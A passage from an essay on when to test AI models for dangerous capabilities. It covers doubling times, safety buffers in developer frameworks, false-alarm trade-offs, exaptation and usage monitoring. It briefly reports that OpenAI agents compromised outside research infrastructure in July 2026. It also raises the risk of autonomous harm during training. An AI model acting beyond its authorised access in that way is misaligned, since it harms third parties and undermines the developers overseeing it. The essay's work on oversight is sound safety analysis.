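Where the table has "none", even continuous testing would find the precursor too late. The developer would have to start preparing safeguards before the precursor appears, choose an earlier precursor, or slow down. If the precursor appears two doublings before the full capability and the developer needs five months to act, continuous testing stops being enough at a doubling time of 2.5 months.

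An assessor who relies on an outdated estimate of the doubling time may not test until after the target has arrived. Suppose the assessor tests every 11 months because the estimate is 8 months, but the true doubling time is 4.7 months. In the worst case, the target arrives 9.4 months after the precursor, and the test meant to find the precursor comes 1.6 months later. The safeguards are then ready 6.6 months after the target arrives.

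The formula also assumes that the test never misses the precursor. To leave time for a second test in case the first one misses it, the assessor has to halve the gap, from 4.4 months to 2.2.

The number of doublings is the least certain of the three inputs. An assessor who treats 5-hour tasks as the precursor to 20-hour tasks is assuming two doublings. But the assumption that the ability becomes dangerous at 20 hours is a guess, and nobody can check it until the target capability has appeared. The doubling time has at least been measured, although the published values in the table range from 4.2 to 8 months and may not apply to the component in question.

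Five months to act is also a guess, but a developer can improve it by timing its own past responses. Five months is not excessive, because large studies of whether a model helps people do harm can take months to plan, run and analyse, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). Telling a government institute first, as Pistillo and Stix propose, could use up more of that time.

Capabilities rise in jumps as new models arrive. If one model is two doublings better than the last, the precursor and the target appear together, and testing on a timetable would give no warning. An assessor should therefore test every new model before anyone uses it, and use the formula to decide how often to retest existing models as people find better harnesses and prompts.

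A missed deadline matters more when the harm could occur before release. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a developer who finds a dangerous ability in a finished model can still prevent misuse by not releasing it, provided nobody steals the model first. But if the concern is a model acting on its own, testing after training may be too late, because the model could do harm during training or internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised outside research infrastructure before the company had placed any model at its highest level of cyber risk. For risks of this kind, the developer needs the warning before training the next model.

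### Safety buffers in company and EU documents

Developers were using a similar idea before anyone had good estimates of doubling times. Barnett and Thiergart call the distance between a precursor and the dangerous ability a *safety buffer*. They find it stated openly in the first versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They think OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy depend on it without stating it.

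Anthropic's 2023 policy measured the buffer in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. Warning tests were meant to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at the dangerous level, and Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase and at least every three months. In the worst case, the precursor appears just after a test, and the next test comes at four times the effective compute. Effective compute could then grow only another 1.5 times (6 ÷ 4) before reaching the dangerous level. If a training run had taken 60 days to reach that second test and continued at the same speed, it would use up the remaining margin in another 30 days.

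Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also called for early-warning tests with a buffer before each *critical capability level*, the point at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests after every more than twofold increase in effective compute or major advance in methods. Smaller increases between tests make surprises less likely, but an assessor can't tell from these multiples alone how many months are left, because that depends on how quickly the developer increases effective compute.

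The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to the formula. It asks companies to define tiers of risk, leave a safety margin, and estimate when they expect to have a model above the highest tier they have already reached. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points such as a date or an amount of computing power. Since companies choose their own tiers and trigger points, the code doesn't guarantee a sufficient gap. But companies have to write down an expected date, which gives regulators a forecast to check later, unlike a multiple of computing power.

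Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and published risk reports. According to press reports, it also dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This change affects the value of a warning more than the choice of test does. In the formula, *A* is the time until safeguards are in place, so if a company continues development without them, *A* has no limit and testing more often doesn't help.

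All of these documents require somebody to know how far the precursor is from the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can justify such an estimate, and add that evaluations can at best show the latest point at which a developer must act. I think they are right about the estimates in the early policies, which companies made before they had seen many precursors followed by the dangerous capabilities. That is a reason to replace a fixed buffer as evidence comes in, but a weaker reason to go without one, because a developer with no buffer is in effect assuming that it can respond instantly.

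### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

We can see how the formula would have performed by treating "High" in OpenAI's framework as a precursor to "Critical", although the framework does not describe it that way. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at High, and requires them during development as well for a model at Critical. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at High for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first at Critical.

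The two dates are 6.8 months apart. Allowing five months to act, the longest safe gap between tests would have been 1.8 months. An assessor who had assumed two doublings and used AISI's February estimate would have tested every 4.4 months. In the worst case, safeguards would then have been 2.6 months late, or more than nine months late using the original 8-month estimate.

We can't tell which input was wrong. If the levels were two doublings apart, the doubling time was 3.4 months, shorter than any estimate in the table. If the doubling time was 4.7 months, the levels were only about one and a half doublings apart. The true interval may also have been different from the one between the announcements. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, so the model may have been below that level, and OpenAI had said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

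A developer can lengthen *nT* by slowing its own work, which no outside assessor can do. In August, for example, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It also restricted the most powerful cyber features when it began to release the model in September. But a developer can't slow its competitors, and if it stops only after reaching a dangerous level, it has already trained a dangerous model.

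### Weighing false alarms against missed warnings

An assessor can always get more warning by choosing an earlier precursor or setting the warning level lower, but this also causes more false alarms. Suppose responding to an alarm costs *C*, for example in delayed products and staff time, and would prevent a harm of size *L* if the danger is real. Responding is worthwhile if the probability of danger exceeds *C*/*L*. If *L* is 50 times *C*, the threshold is 2%. If the response would prevent only half of the harm, the threshold rises to 4%.

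The same reasoning helps choose between warning levels. Suppose 5 of every 100 models will soon have a dangerous ability. A low warning level catches 95% of those models but goes off for 20% of the harmless ones, while a high level catches 70% and goes off for 2%.

| Per 100 models | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low warning level | 0.25 | 19 |
| High warning level | 1.5 | 1.9 |

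The low level produces about 17 more false alarms but prevents 1.25 misses, so it is the better choice if a miss is at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems very likely for self-replication but doubtful for automated social science.

An assessor can improve this trade-off by starting with a smaller response to each alarm. In the example, suppose each alarm at either level leads to a closer test that is a tenth as burdensome as a full response, clears 90% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 5% of the dangerous models. The low warning level is then the better choice if a miss is at least about three times as harmful as an unnecessary full response. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a similar arrangement, in which researchers use scores from cheap benchmarks to predict how much a new model would help people do harm. They would run the slow studies with human participants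 only as spot checks, or when the prediction passes a set threshold.

The closer test takes time as well as money. If it adds a month to *A*, the gap between routine tests needs to fall from 4.4 months to 3.4. Otherwise, the assessor will lose some of the warning that the lower level was meant to provide.

False alarms also do harm that these sums don't include. Staff who have dealt with nineteen of them may not take the next one seriously, and managers may raise the threshold for a warning to make the alarms stop. A false alarm can also keep a new model from people who need it, such as defenders who could have used it to repair their software. A developer can limit this harm by deciding beforehand what each warning level triggers, so that an early, uncertain sign leads to another test or tighter security, and only stronger evidence stops a release.

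## Watching for new uses

All of these forecasts track an ability's progress towards a use the assessor already has in mind. An ability can also become important without improving, when somebody finds a new purpose for it or when a new tool or partner technology makes it useful. Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio give the example of the magnetron, the part of a radar set that produces microwaves, in *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*. In 1945 an engineer at Raytheon noticed that a magnetron had melted a candy bar in his pocket, and in 1947 the company introduced the first microwave oven. An assessor who judged magnetrons by how well radar sets worked would have had no warning of the oven.

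### Wings that could warm before they could fly

Mivart's objection applies to insect wings too, since a stub too short for flight seems to have no use. Kingsolver and Koehl (1985), in *Aerodynamics, Thermoregulation, and the Evolution of Insect Wings*, tested this with physical models of early insects, some wingless and others with wings of different lengths. In a wind tunnel, they measured how wings affected gliding, slow falling and stability in the air. They also measured how much the wings warmed the body.

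Short wings had no significant effect on any aerodynamic measurement, but they warmed the body a good deal. Extra length soon stopped adding warmth, and only then began to affect how the model moved through the air. Kingsolver and Koehl concluded that selection for warmth, but not for flight, could have enlarged the first small wings until they were long enough to help in the air.

They also found that a structure can change its function without changing its shape. In larger insects, wings began to have aerodynamic effects at a smaller fraction of body length. Suppose the threshold is 60% of body length in a small insect and 30% in a large one. Wings at 40% would only warm the small insect but would help the large one in the air, so a line of insects could gain a new use for its wings by evolving larger bodies. A fall in price can also give an AI ability new uses. If a model reads contracts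 no better than last year's model but costs a hundredth as much, a company can afford to have it check every contract the company has ever signed.

Later researchers have proposed other first uses for wings. *Locomotor performance of insects with rudimentary wings* describes living stoneflies that raise their wings to the wind and sail across water without flapping. Even the smallest wings made them significantly faster than wingless ones, and performance improved steadily with wing size. Kingsolver and Koehl had not tested sailing, so their finding that short wings had no aerodynamic use held only for the uses they tested.

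In *Thoracic and abdominal outgrowths in early pterygotes*, Prokop, Rosová and colleagues (2023) examined fossil insect larvae more than 300 million years old. The larvae had flaps along the abdomen that resembled their developing wings and had short filaments, rather like the gills of some mayflies. This suggests that the forerunners of wings helped insects breathe in water. Prokop and colleagues acknowledge that recent studies mostly support an ancestor that lived on land, which counts against gills and probably against sailing. Nobody has settled which use came first. Kingsolver and Koehl's measurements are good evidence of what small wings could do, but much weaker evidence of how early insects used them.

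### Where the 40% figure for drugs comes from

Ferreira, Reisz and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying exaptation in scientific evolution*, cite an estimate that about 40% of drugs "have started as something else". The estimate comes from Andriani and colleagues, but they counted new uses rather than drugs.

The researchers studied 83 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1998 and 2000. These drugs had 151 uses when they entered the market and gained another 430 by 2013. The researchers measured how far apart the old and new diseases were in a standard medical classification. Two people then looked at how the drug worked in each case and judged whether the new use served a different market. The researchers also excluded uses published before the drug went on sale. They counted 179 of the 430 new uses, or 42%, as exaptations.

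That is 31% of all 581 uses, old and new. Of the 83 drugs, 46 had no exaptations, so 37, or 45%, had at least one. The 45% is close to the quoted figure by coincidence. Having an exaptation means only that a drug gained a second use far from its first.

The 42% also depends heavily on a single drug, evidently thalidomide, which had 45 exaptations, a quarter of the total in the sample. Without those 45, the share would be about 35%. Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative, and its makers withdrew it after it caused severe malformations in unborn children. In 1964 a doctor gave it to a patient with a painful complication of leprosy, hoping only to sedate him, and the complication cleared up.

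The result also depends on the coders' judgement. The medical classification alone would have put the share at 52%, but the coders rejected 62 of the uses it picked out. The number of new uses depends partly on how hard people look for them. According to *Missing Markets for Innovation* (2026), a report from the American think tank ITIF, companies develop new uses when they can get enforceable exclusive rights to them, and research declines sharply when they can't.

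Some of the details are more useful to an AI assessor than the headline figure. For the drugs approved in 1998, the number of new uses grew by only 20% between 2003 and 2013, so about five-sixths of the uses known after fifteen years were already known after five. An earlier study that Andriani and colleagues cite found that users, not manufacturers, had discovered most new uses. About 95% of the radical new uses, such as the first good treatment for a disease, were exaptations. There were only about twenty radical uses, seven of them for thalidomide, but they suggest that the most important new uses may come from fields the developer knows little about.

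Andriani and colleagues counted a new use only when there was demand for it. By their definition, a shop that sells cake pans as flying discs has found a new use for them, but a designer who only imagines throwing one has not. This rule is sensible for measuring innovation, but an assessor of a dangerous ability can't wait for demand and has to count a convincing demonstration as well.

### A physics paper that found a second field

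Ferreira and colleagues looked for changes of use in science. They sorted more than 450,000 physics articles into fields according to which articles cited one another, and then calculated how widely each paper's citations were spread:

*S* = −(1 ÷ log *N*) × Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of fields that cite the paper and *p*ᵢ is the share of its citations from field *i*. The score is 1 if the citations are spread evenly and 0 if they all come from one field.

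The main example is a 1947 paper by P. R. Wallace on graphite, which consists of stacked sheets of carbon. Wallace worked out how electrons behave in a single sheet only to make the calculation for graphite easier. Decades later, physicists learned to isolate such sheets, now called graphene, and his paper became a basic reference on the material. Articles on graphene have cited it 613 times, compared with 33 times by articles in the field he wrote it for.

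The score alone cannot show whether a new field is just starting to replace the old one or has nearly finished, and records of AI use have the same weakness. If 90% of a year's citations come from the old field and 10% from the new one, *S* is 0.47. It rises to 1 when the two fields are equal, then falls back to 0.47 when the new field supplies 90%. It is therefore important to record which categories of use are growing as well as how varied the uses are.

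Ferreira and colleagues found ten more papers with a similar pattern, mostly among the 200 most cited. These examples don't show how common such changes are, because the researchers studied famous papers and chose the examples by the shape of their curves. One of the papers, on spin echoes, is important in nuclear magnetic resonance, but that field did not show up in the data. The researchers think people in the field cite the paper in journals outside the collection they studied. A new use can be very common and still be missing from the records an assessor has.

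### New uses for AI models

People have found new uses for language models in this way several times. In February 2019, OpenAI reported that GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next token on web pages, could translate some French into English. The translations were poor, but the training text contained only a little French because OpenAI had deliberately filtered out pages in other languages. In mid-2020, users of GPT-3 found that it could write simple code for web pages, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for programming. OpenAI then trained a version, Codex, on large amounts of code. In OpenAI's 2021 tests, Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems on the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. Programming began as a by-product capability, and a test that credited only complete solutions would not have detected it.

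In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company showed that a model built to avoid harmful molecules could be made to look for them instead.

A new tool, like a new purpose, can make an existing capability more useful. A model's ability to write correct computer commands was once useful only to people who would copy and run them. After developers added harnesses, agents could use the same skill to work unaided. Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills, which may have come from its coding ability, are a less clear example because the underlying ability also improved.

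### What usage records show

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, studied messages to the consumer versions of the chatbot. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Over about the same period, technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% to 5% of messages.

The number of programming messages more than doubled even as their share fell from 12% to 5%, because the total number of messages grew almost sixfold. The researchers also suggested that programmers were moving to coding tools outside ChatGPT, which the study did not cover. An assessor should therefore look at counts as well as shares, and consider where else the same activity might be happening.

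Anthropic's Economic Index report of the same month shows another kind of change. Over about eight months, the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a complete task, instead of working through it with the model, rose from 27% to 39%. A record of topics alone would not have shown this, because the topic can be the same either way. The change matters to an assessor because people who hand over a whole task are less likely to catch a mistake halfway through.

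These figures are more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to how people use AI now. Both companies also sorted conversations mainly into categories chosen beforehand. Anthropic used a US government list of the tasks that make up existing jobs, so a use that isn't part of any existing job ends up in the nearest category or in none. Anthropic's separate tool, Clio, groups similar conversations without a fixed list, so it is better suited to finding new uses. But even a perfect record of conversations would rarely show what people do with the answers.

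### The argument that nobody can list the uses

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and several co-authors argue that nobody can list all the possible uses of a thing in advance, because what it can do depends on its surroundings and on who is using it. Gabora, Scott and Kauffman (2013), in *A Quantum Model of Exaptation*, give the example of a car tyre, which became part of a swing when someone thought of it as a seat. New surroundings keep appearing, and some exist only because of earlier changes of use. The swim bladder, for instance, influenced which species and ways of life evolved after it. On this view, a forecaster can't give every future use a probability, because that would require a complete list of uses.

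Gabora and colleagues tried to describe changes of function with mathematics borrowed from quantum mechanics, though they don't claim that quantum physics causes these changes. They represent a trait as a weighted combination of the forms it could take, which depend on the function being considered. Someone still has to list every relevant context, which they concede limits what the model can predict.

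Their argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have covered every use, and it supports Barnett and Thiergart's doubt that evaluators can think of every way a future model might cause harm. It is a much weaker reason not to look for likely uses. Andriani and colleagues, who accept much of Kauffman's view, say that most exaptations rely on the same phenomenon as the original use, and that people could in principle foresee these by analogy. Radio astronomy, for example, uses the same physics as radar. The rarer cases depend on something nobody knew. Marsilid, a tuberculosis drug, became the first antidepressant when the idea of treating depression with a synthetic chemical was close to heresy.

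An assessor can also estimate how much a sample has missed without listing what is missing. By a method known as the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next observation belongs to a category not yet seen is roughly

number of categories seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

If 10,000 conversations fall into 300 categories, 40 of which appear only once, the chance that the next conversation is of a new kind is about 0.4%. A service with a million conversations a day would have about 4,000 such conversations daily. The method assumes that future conversations come from the same mix as past ones, so it is least reliable just after a new tool or a new group of users arrives. It also doesn't measure how harmful the unseen uses might be. Sampling can find most of today's common uses, but the assessor has to repeat it as circumstances change.

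### A monitoring routine

An assessor can begin with a register of abilities and their known uses. Each entry should include what currently stops people from using the ability in other ways, because that is what a new tool might change. An imaginary entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ability | Working out where a photograph was taken |
| Model and date of last test | Model A, March 2026 |
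| Known uses | Checking news pictures, sorting holiday photographs |
| What limits other uses | No access to maps, too expensive for thousands of pictures |
| Worst plausible new use | Finding out where a stranger lives |
| Retest if | A harness adds map search, the price falls tenfold, or the developer publishes the weights |

For a precursor, the entry should also list the ability's other uses, since a second use caused the false alarms in Howe's experiments.

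The assessor then retests when tools or access change, even if the model has not. Nobody can test every combination. With 50 abilities and 20 tools, there are 1,000 pairs, and 9,500 ways to combine one ability with two tools. But a new tool adds only 50 pairs, so the assessor can realistically go through the register each time a tool is added and test the pairs that could do the most harm. The assessor does the same when access changes. If a developer opens a model to millions of people after a trial with a few hundred companies, the model is no more able, but far more people are experimenting with it.

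The next step in the routine is to search usage records for new categories of use. The search should include conversations that fit no existing category, and the assessor should regularly regroup a sample from scratch instead of only sorting it into the old categories. The drug study suggests searching most often in the first few years after release, but AI products change much faster than drugs, so the timing may differ. When a new category appears, the assessor adds it to the register and checks whether the existing tests cover it.

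Outside specialists can suggest uses that nobody has recorded yet. The most important new uses of drugs were usually far from the original ones, so the assessor should invite people from distant fields as well as experts in the model's main use. They should all be able to try the model itself, because a written description may leave out the feature that matters to them. Like drug companies, they also need pay or some other reason to look for new uses.

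Two groups that list uses separately can give a rough estimate of how many uses both have missed. If one group finds 20 uses, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to notice the obvious uses first.

### Privacy costs and blind spots

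People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and employers' plans, so searching these records threatens their privacy even when the purpose is safety. Staff may read things they don't need to know, and stored conversations can leak or end up in court. Developers can reduce these risks by having software summarise conversations, remove personal details and report only groups above a minimum size. They can also require a specific warning and a recorded reason before staff open an individual conversation.

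These protections make rare uses harder to find. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves a new and dangerous use. A sample of a million would contain about ten of them, but if the system hides every group smaller than 50, the assessor would need a sample of about five million to have an even chance of seeing the group. If records are deleted early, an assessor who notices a new use also can't find out when it began. A developer could set a lower minimum group size for a few categories of severe harm and a higher one for everything else, but it would have to choose those categories in advance.

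Many uses leave no record with the developer. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it privately, and some business customers have contracts that prevent the developer from keeping their data. A user with bad intentions can divide a task among several accounts or several companies' models, so that each part looks harmless. Usage records also don't show abilities that nobody has tried to use. In these cases an assessor has to rely on specialists, direct tests and reports from the people affected, who may be the first to notice a harmful use.
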